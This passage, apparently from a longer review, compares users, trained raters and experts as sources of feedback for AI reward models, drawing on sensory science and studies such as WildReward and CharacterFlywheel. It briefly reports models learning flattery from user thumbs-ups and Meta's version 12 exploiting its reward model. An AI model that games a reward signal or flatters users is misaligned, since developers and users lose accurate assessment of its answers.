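Another argument is based on what users know. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that people now ask chatbots about so many subjects that hired annotators often won't know the topic, and they call users the best experts on answers to their own questions. Their claim is surely right about what the user wanted, and often right about work users can check, such as code they can run. It is less convincing when people ask because they don't know the answer.

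### From follow-up messages to scores

Users' judgments are hard to collect because few users bother to rate an answer, but they do write back. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from these follow-up messages alone, with no preference labels from annotators. The messages came from WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs.

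In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A method that learned only from positive follow-ups would therefore have little data. The researchers used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to read each message in context and assign it one of five levels of satisfaction. They told the model to choose the neutral level when the evidence was weak. The messages in this table are invented examples.

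| Level | A message of this kind | Score used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is useless." | 1 |
| Error correction | "No, the meeting is on Tuesday." | 2 |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Now write a poem about rain." | None (dropped) |
| Positive engagement | "How would that work for a bigger team?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, thank you." | 4 |

The researchers then corrected the labels in two ways. First, they looked for hidden approval among the neutral messages. If a user had reacted well to another answer within two turns, and the two messages were similar in meaning, they counted the neutral case as positive. This added about 12,310 examples, and the assumption held for 90% of the 20 cases they checked. Second, they searched the complaints for users who were annoyed because the model had rightly refused an improper request, and corrected 572 such labels.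 Dropping the remaining neutral cases left about 186,000 rated answers.

These labels rate one answer at a time, so the Bradley–Terry rule, which needs pairs, does not fit them. Peng and colleagues trained their model to estimate three probabilities for each answer: that the user's satisfaction is above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The score is

R = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

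If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6, which is the average satisfaction level the model predicts. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, this score is interpretable on its own, so a developer can use it to compare answers to different questions.

The larger of the two resulting models chose the better answer 69.7% of the time on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which the worse answer often has the more attractive style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, an older and easier test, the larger model scored 86.0% and trailed seven of the eight. It ranked in the middle on a test drawn from human preferences, which is surprising for a model trained on users' messages. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback source, because Peng and colleagues started from Qwen3 models, while the conventional reward models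 were built on other, mostly older ones. The results show that users' messages are enough to build a competitive reward model. To show that they are better than annotators' labels, the researchers would have had to train the same starting model on both.

Their experiment on the number of users better isolates the cause of its result. They built pairs of equally sized training sets, one with feedback from ten times as many people as the other. The set with more people consistently produced the better reward model. Companies with millions of users can easily exploit this, unlike a company with 29 annotators.

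Correcting the 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, had a large effect on the smaller model. In tests, its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 90.4% on requests where refusing was right, but fell from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was right. Peng and colleagues stress the gain, but someone with a harmless question may see the change as a loss. The researchers, not users, made the correction, after deciding that certain users were wrong to complain.

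### Finding the careless users

Supporters of trained raters object that a developer has little to check a user's click against. Cai and Li offer a check that works without any control over what users ask. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Ordinarily both would come from the same model. Cai and Li propose to take one from a stronger model, A, and the other from a weaker one, B. People who read the answers should choose A more often than not, while people who click at random will choose it half the time. In their formula,

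P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a user picks A 74% of the time when fully attentive (η = 1), 62% when half attentive (η = 0.5) and 50% when choosing at random (η = 0).

Nobody can observe attentiveness directly, so a standard statistical procedure called expectation-maximization estimates it. The procedure starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across all users. It then uses each person's record of choices to calculate how probable each level of attentiveness is for that person, revises the overall guess to match, and repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize. The developer can then discard the labels of people who are probably careless.

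This works better when each person makes more comparisons. Over 50 comparisons, the attentive user in the example picks A 37 times on average, and a coin-tosser has less than one chance in a thousand of picking it at least that often. Over ten comparisons, the attentive user picks A about seven times on average, and a coin-tosser has a 17% chance of picking it at least seven times.

Users' choices alone are also ambiguous. A fully attentive user picks A 60% of the time if μ is 0.6, and so does a nearly careless one (η = 0.2) if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons to determine μ, so the standard for users still comes from a few trained judges.

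The evidence so far comes from simulation. Cai and Li created 400 artificial users who each judged 50 pairs of answers, with an existing reward model standing in for the attentive reader. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by one to six percentage points, depending on the set-up. When both answers came from the same model, the filter had no usable signal and the win rate stayed at 59%.

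The method's main weakness is treating a preference for the weaker model's answers as a sign of carelessness. Simulated users conceal this because they have no tastes of their own. But a real user who wants short, plain replies may have good reason to prefer the smaller model, and the filter would throw out that person's labels. Ranking the olive tasters by their agreement with the average was misleading in the same way. Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that all attentive users prefer A equally often, and suggest grouping users where that is false. The case for ordinary users starts from their authority, so it matters a good deal whether the filter removes inattention or minority taste.

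### Is user feedback just noise?

All this would be wasted effort if users' reactions taught models nothing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found them a poor source of training data. They collected conversations in which a user had complained about an answer and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write the answer again. In one version it saw only the original request. In the other it also saw the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations for each version. These are the scores for the WildChat conversations:

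| Model and test | Before training | Trained on rewrites without the complaint | Trained on rewrites with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench consists of 80 fairly short questions, and there the complaints helped. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, they did harm, and Vicuna ended up worse than it had started. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the person wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows them less closely. Praise brought a different problem. Users tended to praise a model for answering requests it should have refused, and some did so to coax it into going further. (Whether users approve of what is good for them in more ordinary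 cases is a separate question.)

Some of the noise may come from the software used to detect feedback in users' messages. Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini against their own reading of whole conversations and found that it detected only 36% of the feedback, and that about 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Researchers also disagree on what to look for. In a small hand-labelled sample from WildChat, Liu and colleagues found feedback in 30 of 34 first follow-ups, whereas Peng and colleagues' software found it in 18% of follow-ups from the same source. Liu and colleagues treat a request for missing information as a complaint, while Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as a sign of satisfaction, so the same message could easily count as a failure in one project and a success in the other.

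Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual way of scoring results hides the value of user feedback. They had two models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback, and an AI judge checked whether each revision fixed the problem. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, feedback raised the share of issues fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26% to 53% for a small one, Qwen3-8B. They then asked an AI judge the usual question, which revision was better. In cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the issue, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

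To find out why, the team also planted four kinds of error, one at a time, in 500 good answers, producing 2,000 faulty ones. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete every account. The large model then judged the small model's revisions. It recognized the corrected version 88% of the time when it could repair the error itself without help, but only 72% of the time when it had needed feedback. A model that misses an error when revising an answer is also more likely to miss it when judging one. Users can therefore supply information that AI judges lack. Even a bare statement that something was wrong raised the repair rate by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

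The planted errors provide stronger evidence than the real conversations. With planted errors, the complaint is correct by design, and the AI's verdicts on what had been fixed agreed well with a human's (kappa 0.81). On real conversations kappa was only 0.24, so the rise from 70% to 89% is a rough estimate. The measure also somewhat favours feedback, because it is based on whether a revision addressed the complaint, and only one of the two revisions was written with knowledge of the complaint. If the user was mistaken, a revision that followed the complaint would still count as a fix, and a judge that preferred the other version might be right.

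Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train a model on the feedback. They gave it to the model when it revised its answer. They expect that the benefit would survive training, but they have not tested this. An AI judge also produced Liu and colleagues' scores, so the same blind spot may have lowered them, but it would have to be very large to explain all of Mistral's drop from 51.7 to 31.8.

Before running the test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints that applied only to the person who made them, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and only then said it should be vegan. Their software kept 47.9% of the complaints as relevant to anyone asking the same question, and a human reviewer accepted 86% of a sample of its decisions. The removed complaints may be accurate about what those users wanted, but a single model trained on them for everyone would start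 giving vegan recipes to people who had asked only for pasta.

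## The case for dividing the task

A user's complaint that a pasta recipe isn't vegan combines a fact about the recipe with a fact about the user. A trained rater can check whether the recipe contains cheese, but only the user knows whether cheese is a problem. Supporters of dividing the task therefore want trained raters or domain experts to describe the answers and ordinary users to show how much they like them. Food companies have traditionally divided the work this way, and they use a statistical method called preference mapping to combine the results.

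### Matching judges to tests

According to Lawless, the "central dogma" of sensory evaluation is that the method must fit the question. It follows that different questions need different people. Members of a descriptive panel need normal senses and enough motivation to keep attending, but they don't have to buy the product. Participants in a test of liking must use the product regularly, but researchers don't test how sharp their senses are. Researchers don't ask panelists whether they like the product, and they are wary of asking consumers about properties such as astringency (the drying feel of strong tea), which people often have to learn from examples.

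The guidelines in the Society of Sensory Professionals' *Sensory Data Publications* are strict about only half of this rule. Researchers should never use a trained panel to measure liking, but they may let consumers rate the strength of an attribute if they need less detail. (The ban on consumers describing products is the half that Ares and Varela attack.)

Panels are a poor guide to what customers like, partly because training changes how people taste. While a panel builds its vocabulary, its members drop words that express likes or dislikes. They also drop words such as "creaminess" that combine several sensations, since each term should cover only one. After months of reporting bitterness as a number, whether or not they enjoy it, panelists no longer judge coffee the way customers do. They can also learn to reliably detect differences too small for customers to care about.

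Panels are also too small to measure what a market prefers. A panel leader treats disagreement about how salty a soup is as an error and retrains the panelists, but when shoppers disagree about whether they like the soup, neither side is wrong, and the company needs to know how many people hold each view. Lawless puts the usual size of a descriptive panel at 8 to 12 people and that of a consumer test at 100 or more, rising to 300 when a company wants to support an advertising claim. If 60% of a market prefers a new recipe, a random sample of 10 people will fail to produce a majority for it 37% of the time, compared with about 3% for a sample of 100. Recruiters also choose panelists for their ability rather than at random, so a larger panel of the same kind would still not represent the market.

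### Preference mapping, step by step

Dividing the work leaves a company with two sets of numbers. If the panel scores a soup 9 for saltiness and consumers give it 5.8 for liking, a cook can't tell from these figures whether to add salt or take it out. Preference mapping connects the two sets by predicting consumers' liking from the panel's descriptions.

The method would also work for AI answers. In this invented example, a trained panel scores four answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy and warmth, and users rate how much they like each answer from 1 to 9.

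| Answer | Accuracy (panel) | Warmth (panel) | Mean liking (users) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5.8 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 5.4 |
| D | 9 | 5 | 6.2 |

The simplest version of the method is a linear model, in which every extra point on an attribute adds or subtracts the same amount of liking. The analyst looks for the starting value and the two weights that bring the predictions as close as possible to the users' ratings. Closeness here means the smallest total of squared errors. For these answers the result is

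liking = 1 + 0.3 × accuracy + 0.5 × warmth

Answer A, for example, gets 1 + 2.4 + 1.0 = 4.4. The equation fits all four answers exactly because the numbers are invented; it would not fit real ratings exactly. With these weights, an extra point of warmth raises liking by 0.5 and an extra point of accuracy raises it by 0.3. Finding the weights took both groups, because the panel never said what it liked and the users could not have supplied the scores.

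The developer can now predict how users will receive an answer that none of them has seen. If the panel scores a new answer 7 for accuracy and 8 for warmth, the prediction is 1 + 2.1 + 4.0 = 7.1, higher than for any of the original four answers.

That prediction assumes that more warmth is always better, but a very warm answer can become gushing, just as a soup can become too salty. In an ideal-point model, liking rises up to an optimum and falls beyond it. The following equation has an optimum for warmth at 6.2 and keeps accuracy linear:

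liking = 5 + 0.15 × accuracy − 0.1 × (warmth − 6.2)²

Its predictions for the four answers are 4.4, 5.9, 5.4 and 6.2, all within 0.1 of the users' ratings. But for the new answer it predicts only 5.7, which is below the rating of answer D. The developer can hardly choose between the two models using the existing data, because none of the four answers scored above 7 for warmth. The developer would have to show users some very warm answers and see whether liking falls.

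Another, more direct way to look for an optimum is a just-about-right scale, on which consumers say whether a product has too little, too much, or about the right amount of something. Lawless limits the method to simple attributes that people can recognize clearly. Users could probably say whether an answer was too long, but often not whether it was accurate enough.

Real panels score a dozen or more attributes, and many of these rise and fall together, as sourness and astringency do. Analysts therefore usually start by using principal component analysis to compress the scores into two dimensions, and draw a map on which similar products lie close together. They then fit a model to each consumer separately. The linear model represents each consumer as an arrow pointing towards the products that person likes more. In the ideal-point model, each consumer has a favourite point on the map, and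 liking falls with distance from it.

### Mixing the ideal apple juice

Researchers seldom make the product that their map identifies as ideal and serve it to new people, but Jeong, Kwak and colleagues (2024) did so with apple juice in *Validation of Optimization Methods for Sensory Characteristics*. Eight panelists, trained for 16 hours over three months, scored seven Korean juices on 12 attributes, and 160 consumers rated how much they liked each juice. For each consumer, the researchers marked the region of the map where the model predicted above-average liking. They took the spot where most of these regions overlapped as the ideal juice. It fell inside a triangle formed by three existing juices, so they could make it by mixing 36% of one, 9% of another and 54% of the third.

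Eighty new consumers gave this blend an average of 6.3 out of 9. They also tasted two of the juices that had done well in the first test, which scored 6.2 and 4.9. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the blend was better than both, but the evidence supports this only for the second juice, because a difference of 0.1 is far too small. Worryingly, that second juice had been the favourite in the first test. The preferences of those 160 people evidently did not carry over to the next 80, which limits how reliable a map based on such data can be.

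Food companies don't let panels decide what is good, and a drink made with corn syrup and only 10% juice shows why. The panel gave it the highest score of all for artificial flavour, 9.8 out of 15, and one of the two lowest for apple flavour, 3.1 against 8.6 for a pure apple juice. An expert on apples might well have rejected it, but consumers liked it about as much as the blend designed to please them.

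The study also raises doubts about whether the panel was necessary. The 160 consumers rated the same 12 attributes, half of them on a five-point scale and half by marking a line. They missed some things that the panel caught. On the five-point scale, for example, they gave the syrup drink 2.8 for apple flavour and the pure juice 2.5, not a significant difference. But when Jeong and colleagues built maps from the consumers' scores, the resulting blends earned 6.2 and 6.7, not significantly different from the 6.3 for the blend based on the panel's scores. Supporters of the traditional division can reply that the panel drew up the list of attributes that the consumers used. But that is a smaller job than scoring every product, and a panel could do it in a few weeks.

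### Too few products and more than one taste

A map needs enough different products to separate the effects of their attributes. In *Descriptive sensory analysis and consumer preferences of bean sauces*, Byarugaba, Nabubuya and Muyonga (2020) had ten trained panelists score five Ugandan sauces on 14 attributes and asked 120 consumers how much they liked them. Brown colour raised liking and lumpiness lowered it. But with only five sauces, many attributes will vary together by chance. If the brownest sauces were also the smoothest, no statistical method could fully separate the effects of colour and smoothness. The consumers were also not typical customers, since they were students and staff of the food technology department that supplied the panel. AI developers can get enough products more easily because they can generate thousands of answers and vary one attribute at a time.

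An average of people's preferences can also match nobody's actual preference. *Exploring The Sensory and Aroma Characteristics of Rakı* (Darıcı, 2026) combined scores from eight assessors, each with at least 300 hours of training, and ratings from 100 consumers for nine brands of rakı, a Turkish aniseed spirit. Older, frequent drinkers preferred complex, strong and rather harsh versions. Younger, occasional drinkers wanted a smoother drink and disliked the yellowish tint that comes from oak barrels. A distiller who aimed for the middle might have pleased neither group. Preference mapping starts from individual consumers, so the analyst can see such a split before averaging, whereas a reward model fitted to pooled preference labels has already averaged the groups together.

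### Scoring the separate qualities of an answer

Preference labels don't record why a rater chose one answer over another. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, argue that a model trained on them can pick up accidental patterns, such as a preference for long answers that don't help. Their team at Nvidia collected about 37,000 samples with separate ratings for overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. When length has its own score, a developer can see how much it contributes and decide whether to reward it.

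A version of Meta's Llama 2 model trained on these ratings scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, at the time the highest score for an open model that did not rely on training data from a more powerful one. This does not show that separate ratings work better than plain preference labels, because the models it was compared with came from other companies and differed in many other ways.

The next version of the dataset has 10,679 prompts with two answers each. Raters score each quality from 0 to 4, using a guide printed in *HelpSteer2* (2024). To earn a 4 for correctness, an answer must contain nothing false and leave out no necessary detail. To earn a 4 for helpfulness, it must match the spirit of the request. Raters can also mark that they are unsure about correctness because they could not verify an important point, which is useful information that a thumbs-up does not provide.

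A sensory scientist would find two faults with this form. The first is that its correctness rating combines truth with completeness. A panel leader would split the two, just as they would disallow "creaminess" for combining more than one attribute. The bigger fault is that the same person rates both correctness, which describes the answer, and helpfulness, which depends on what someone else wanted. Under the traditional division, the rater would only describe the answer, and users would judge how helpful it was.

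Users could do that by choosing between answers. The developer would give each answer a reward equal to a weighted sum of the experts' scores, then use the Bradley–Terry rule to find the weights that best explain users' choices. Suppose the weights are again 0.3 for accuracy and 0.5 for warmth. Answer A in the invented example is 2 points more accurate than answer B and 4 points less warm, so its reward is lower by 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the model predicts that about 20% of users will choose it. With five attributes, the developer estimates only five weights, which takes far fewer choices than training a full reward model. But anything missing from the experts' list, such as humour, cannot affect the reward.

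This arrangement has a serious weakness when users can't tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Accuracy will then have no effect on their choices, and its weight in the model will be close to zero, however carefully the experts scored it. If only warmth affected users' choices, the model would predict that answer C, the least accurate of the four, would beat answer A about 92% of the time. Food companies avoid the equivalent problem because they don't rely on consumers to detect salmonella. A developer could likewise reject any answer below a minimum accuracy score and use users' choices to rank the rest, or show users the experts' findings before they choose.

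Developers have not generally let users set the weights. According to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the HelpSteer2 ratings were intended for testing reward models against a single fixed combination of attributes. The paper instead used them to define many targets and tested how well models could adapt to each, an approach that would also allow weights fitted to each user.

Professionals now write detailed criteria for AI companies, often called rubrics, which describe a response more fully than a single score for correctness. A rubric for a question about a child's fever might list the right dose for the child's weight, the maximum number of doses a day and the signs that call for a doctor. A rater or another AI model can check each criterion separately. But if the physician who writes the list also gives five points for the dose and one for a reassuring tone, an expert has decided how much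 each criterion matters as well as what to check. An expert is probably the right person to decide how much the dose should count, but the parents who asked are better judges of how much the tone should.

### Raters as the target, users as the check

The most detailed public account of a company using both groups comes from Meta, which divides the work differently. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use these characters more, but it could not train a model directly on that goal because usage can be measured only after a model is deployed. It therefore needed a score for individual replies.

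Trained raters provided most of that score. They read conversations or chatted with a character themselves, then ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. Before training reward models on the rankings, the researchers removed pairs in which the replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the models would not learn to favour long or emoji-filled replies.

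Ordinary users served mainly as a check on the new model. In a typical test, 10% of traffic went to the new model and 10% to the old one for seven days, with users assigned at random. Nie and colleagues measured the breadth of engagement (roughly how regularly the average user was active) and its depth (the average amount of activity among people who were active at all). They needed both because a model could raise depth just by driving away casual users, leaving mostly heavy users in the average.

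Seven of the eight models released after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement on both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12, whose breadth barely changed and whose depth fell by 2.9%.

Version 12 is the best argument for having users check the raters' score. Training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored highly but people did not find more engaging, and emoji use had jumped. On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Before release, the same comparison on internal conversations had given only 43.7%, which was a warning. Meta afterwards treated any figure above 65% as a danger sign and changed the raters' guidelines to reduce emojis, and the next three versions raised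 engagement again.

Meta also tried to use signals from users as a training target. It built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write feedback. The predictions for continuing and for a thumbs-up agreed closely with the raters' reward model, but Nie and colleagues judged them unsafe to optimize directly.

| Fault | What happens | What a model may learn |
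|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users ignore an early clarifying question and reward the final answer | To write long answers instead of asking what the user wants |
| Ending bias | Users often give a thumbs-up at the end, amid thanks and good-nights | To flatter, a form of sycophancy |
| Uneven ratios | Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, attract a different mix of praise and complaint from others | To recognize the kind of conversation instead of judging the reply |
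| Confounding context | A user's reaction depends on how the earlier conversation went | To judge the mood so far instead of the latest reply |

Meta used the two better signals only to help choose training examples. The model wrote several replies to a message, and the highest-scoring one went into the training data if it was good enough.

Meta collected the two kinds of judgment differently, so these faults do not show that users are worse judges than trained raters. Raters compared two replies to the same message, whereas users reacted to one reply at a time. Two replies to the same message come from the same kind of conversation and have the same history, so the last two faults in the table would largely cancel out if users made comparisons too. Showing users paired answers, which Cai and Li rely on, would be one way to arrange that.

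By the standards of sensory science, Meta gave the raters the wrong job, because whether a reply is engaging is a question of liking, which the field traditionally leaves to users. The raters' disagreements suggest how much depended on taste. In one experiment, three raters judged each pair of replies. The reward model's accuracy rose from 67% to 71% after training on pairs where all three agreed, but stayed at about 59% to 60% when measured against one randomly chosen rater's label per pair. The final reward model also predicted raters' choices less well when they had chatted with the character themselves (65%) than when they had read someone else's conversation (75%). Nie and colleagues attribute this to the changeable nature of live conversation, but outsiders may also judge by simpler and more predictable standards than participants do.

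The rise in engagement is some evidence that the raters guessed users' tastes well enough, but it can't show how well, because each release changed several things at once. Letting users ask for pictures raised breadth by 1.7% on its own, and training on recent conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%. Meta also didn't test a model trained on users' own comparisons, which would have shown whether the raters were needed for this part of the work.

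A company also learns little from usage about qualities that users don't come for. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. This drop may hardly matter in a chat with an invented character, but a week of usage figures would not reveal a similar loss of accuracy in a medical assistant.

Users can also engage more without benefiting more. Nie and colleagues describe the product as centred partly on users' well-being, but they report no measure of it. Someone who chats with a character for an extra hour each night may be enjoying the company or finding it hard to stop, and both count as an improvement in depth.

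## Are trained raters more accurate and more consistent?

Dividing the task makes sense only if trained people describe answers better than users do, which could mean more accurately or more consistently. A rater is accurate if their judgments are right, and consistent if they judge the same thing the same way each time. A rater who always misses the same kind of error is consistent but inaccurate. Researchers can measure consistency by repeating a question, but to measure accuracy they need to know the right answer, and most use the opinions of other experts instead.

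### What practice does for a palate

The food studies that Ares and Varela collect support both sides. In eight of them, published between 1979 and 2013, training made people better at telling samples apart. Other researchers found that practice with feedback helped people identify odours, and that training helped them detect particular flavours in beer. But three studies from 1993 and 1994 found that training had no effect on telling samples apart, and two more found that trained and untrained people could detect equally faint smells. Counting studies this way doesn't measure the size of the effect, but it does suggest that any improvement from training probably doesn't come from a more sensitive nose.

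Chollet, Valentin and Abdi (2005) found a likely explanation in work on beer, where trained tasters did no better than untrained ones on beers they had not tried before. According to Ares and Varela, tasters learn to pick out whatever best separates the samples they practise on, which may be useless for others. For example, someone who has spent weeks tasting lagers that differ mainly in bitterness will have learned to attend to bitterness, which is little help with two beers that differ in sweetness. If judging text works the same way, a developer who moves raters from customer-service replies to legal questions should test them again.

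The first few sessions also bring the largest gains, both in telling samples apart and in agreeing with the rest of the panel. Comparing unpractised consumers with a panel that has trained for 120 hours therefore gives little evidence of how much the last hundred hours help. When researchers average many consumers' scores, much of the panel's advantage disappears. Several teams, including Worch, Lê and Punter (2010), found, as Moskowitz had, that consumers' average scores gave much the same information about products as a trained panel's. These results apply to groups of consumers, not to individuals.

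### Official panels that disagree about olive oil

Olive oil is a hard test of trained tasters because their verdict has legal force. Under European Union rules, a panel of at least eight trained tasters scores an oil for fruitiness, bitterness and pungency, and for defects such as rancidity. The median scores help determine whether a producer can sell the oil as extra virgin or only as virgin, a cheaper grade.

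In 2018 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers reported 30% variability in how different tasting panels classified extra virgin olive oils, according to Olive Oil Times' *Study Links €1.1 B in Losses to Tasting-Panel Variability in Spain*. The figure is hard to interpret because "variability" could mean several things. The associations that commissioned the study also represent companies that bottle and export the oil.

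In a later test by Vilcon, an agribusiness consultancy, a notary prepared 36 coded olive oil samples, which went to 28 officially approved laboratories. Of the 33 samples with an official extra virgin certificate, seven came back as virgin. Panels agreed almost completely about clean, very fruity oils, but almost half of the verdicts on oils near the lower limit of extra virgin were "virgin".

Vilcon estimates that such downgrades have cost Spanish growers more than a billion euros in ten years. But the test can't show that panels are biased against growers, because nearly all the samples had already earned the higher grade, so a mistake by the new panels could only lower it. Some of the borderline oils may have passed the first time by luck. A fairer test would include as many oils that had narrowly failed. The results do show that trained panels are consistent about clear cases and close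 to random on borderline ones. Neither a certificate nor a preference label shows whether the case was clear or borderline.

### Translators and the crowd

The longest-running comparison of expert and crowd judgments of AI output comes from machine translation. The annual WMT conference ranks translation systems by human ratings, and it long relied on crowd workers to rate translations into English. For *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to mark every error in translations from the 2020 contest, with the full document in view. Crowd workers had ranked one human Chinese-to-English translation last of nine, but the professionals ranked it second of ten, behind another human translation.

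The two groups had used different methods, so Freitag and colleagues also had professionals and a new set of crowd workers use the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowd put the same human translation seventh, and the professionals again put it second. For ten English-to-German translations, the gap between the best and worst average scores was also smaller among crowd workers, at 0.46 points compared with 1.84 among professionals. The gap would shrink if raters guessed or gave a good score to anything that reads smoothly.

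Among more recent work, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, compared three groups on English-to-Russian translations.

| Raters | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| Russian speakers with tested English, no translation background required | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, using a more detailed protocol | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

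The first two groups followed nearly the same protocol, yet the second marked five times as many errors as the first. Greater care probably explains this difference, since the second group spent more than four times as long on each passage. Professional knowledge doesn't explain it, because neither group needed a degree in translation.

Raters can mark more errors without being more accurate, because an overzealous rater will also mark good phrases. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, checked for this by comparing raters' marks with those of professional linguists. WMT's raters found only 12% of the errors that a professional had marked, although 62% of their own marks matched a professional's. Even professionals found only 47% of the errors that another professional had marked, and 65% of the serious ones.

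The same researchers also tested how well people pick the better of two translations, the task closest to giving a preference label. Professionals agreed with each other 75.3% of the time. Bilingual assessors without translation training agreed with the professionals 65% of the time when they saw one translation at a time and 68% when they saw the two side by side. An AI evaluator that merged the output of three models scored 69.3% at about a twentieth of the cost of professional annotation, so it was cheaper than the untrained bilinguals and at least as good.

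All these figures treat the professionals' opinion as the truth, which favours anyone who shares their training. *LongEval* (2023) avoided this problem by planting errors in summaries, so the right answers were known in advance. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, compared with 62% for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Guessing would have given about 50%. The Turk workers already had a special qualification and an approval rate above 90%. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) likewise concludes from earlier research that simple qualification filters do not identify good raters.

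This is better evidence of accuracy than agreement among translators is, but it comes from a recruitment test, and errors planted by researchers may be easier to spot than errors made by a model. It also shows the value of writing experience, which the freelancers had before any training in rating.

In *SummEval* (2020), another study of summaries, the experts at first agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did (0.41 against 0.49 on a measure similar to kappa). The experts' agreement rose substantially only after a second round of rating. Judging the two groups by first-round agreement alone would have been misleading, because it favored the crowd workers.

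### Better people or better instructions?

The professionals in the translation studies often had more time and more detailed instructions, as well as more knowledge. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers have to give the same raters different instructions.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), all PhD students, independently sorted texts for a political science task by whether each discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was about 0.27. They then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, sorted the same texts again, and reached 0.64. They may have agreed more partly because they had written the new rules and already read the texts. But several AI models that had done neither also agreed with them more under the new instructions, at between 0.54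 and 0.64.

Across 14 such tasks, crowd workers agreed with the students less than recent AI models did, although all three had the same instructions. So clear rules help a great deal, but they don't make all raters equally good.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence for reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of answer pairs, using a different method for each set. They then trained a model on each set and compared the models' average scores on reward-model benchmarks. Before training on the new labels, the model scored 71.0.

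| What the annotators had | Model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the type of task, the qualities to look for and a guideline for that question | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full protocol required annotators to search the web when a task involved checking facts, and to have an AI model run any code they were judging. They could also consult AI assistants, as long as they made the final decision themselves. Much of the gain therefore came from letting people check answers instead of relying on their impressions.

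The smallest gain may not be real, because models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The AI assistants' own judgments may account for part of the largest gain, but probably not all of it, because letting AI models filter the labels without human guidance added only 0.1 points in a separate test.

Supporters of trained raters can cite this as evidence for written guides and slow checking, but not for hiring different people, since the annotators were the same throughout. It also doesn't support relying on users, who will rarely search the web to verify both answers before choosing one.

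### Seven cheap raters or one expensive one

A developer who can't afford experts can hire several ordinary raters for each comparison and take a majority vote. Suppose that each of seven raters picks the better answer with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent, so that one person's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if at least four of them are, which has the probability

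P = 35p⁴(1 − p)³ + 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

The four terms are the probabilities that exactly four, five, six and seven raters are right. The coefficient 35, for example, is the number of ways to choose four people out of seven. If p is 0.65, the terms are 0.268, 0.298, 0.185 and 0.049, which add up to 0.80. Seven people who are each right 65% of the time are therefore as accurate together as one person who is right 80% of the time. Three such people would reach 72%, and five would reach 76%.

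On these assumptions, a group of five bilingual assessors like those in the translation study, each at 65%, would slightly outperform one professional at 75.3%. The group would also save money if each assessor cost less than a fifth as much as the professional.

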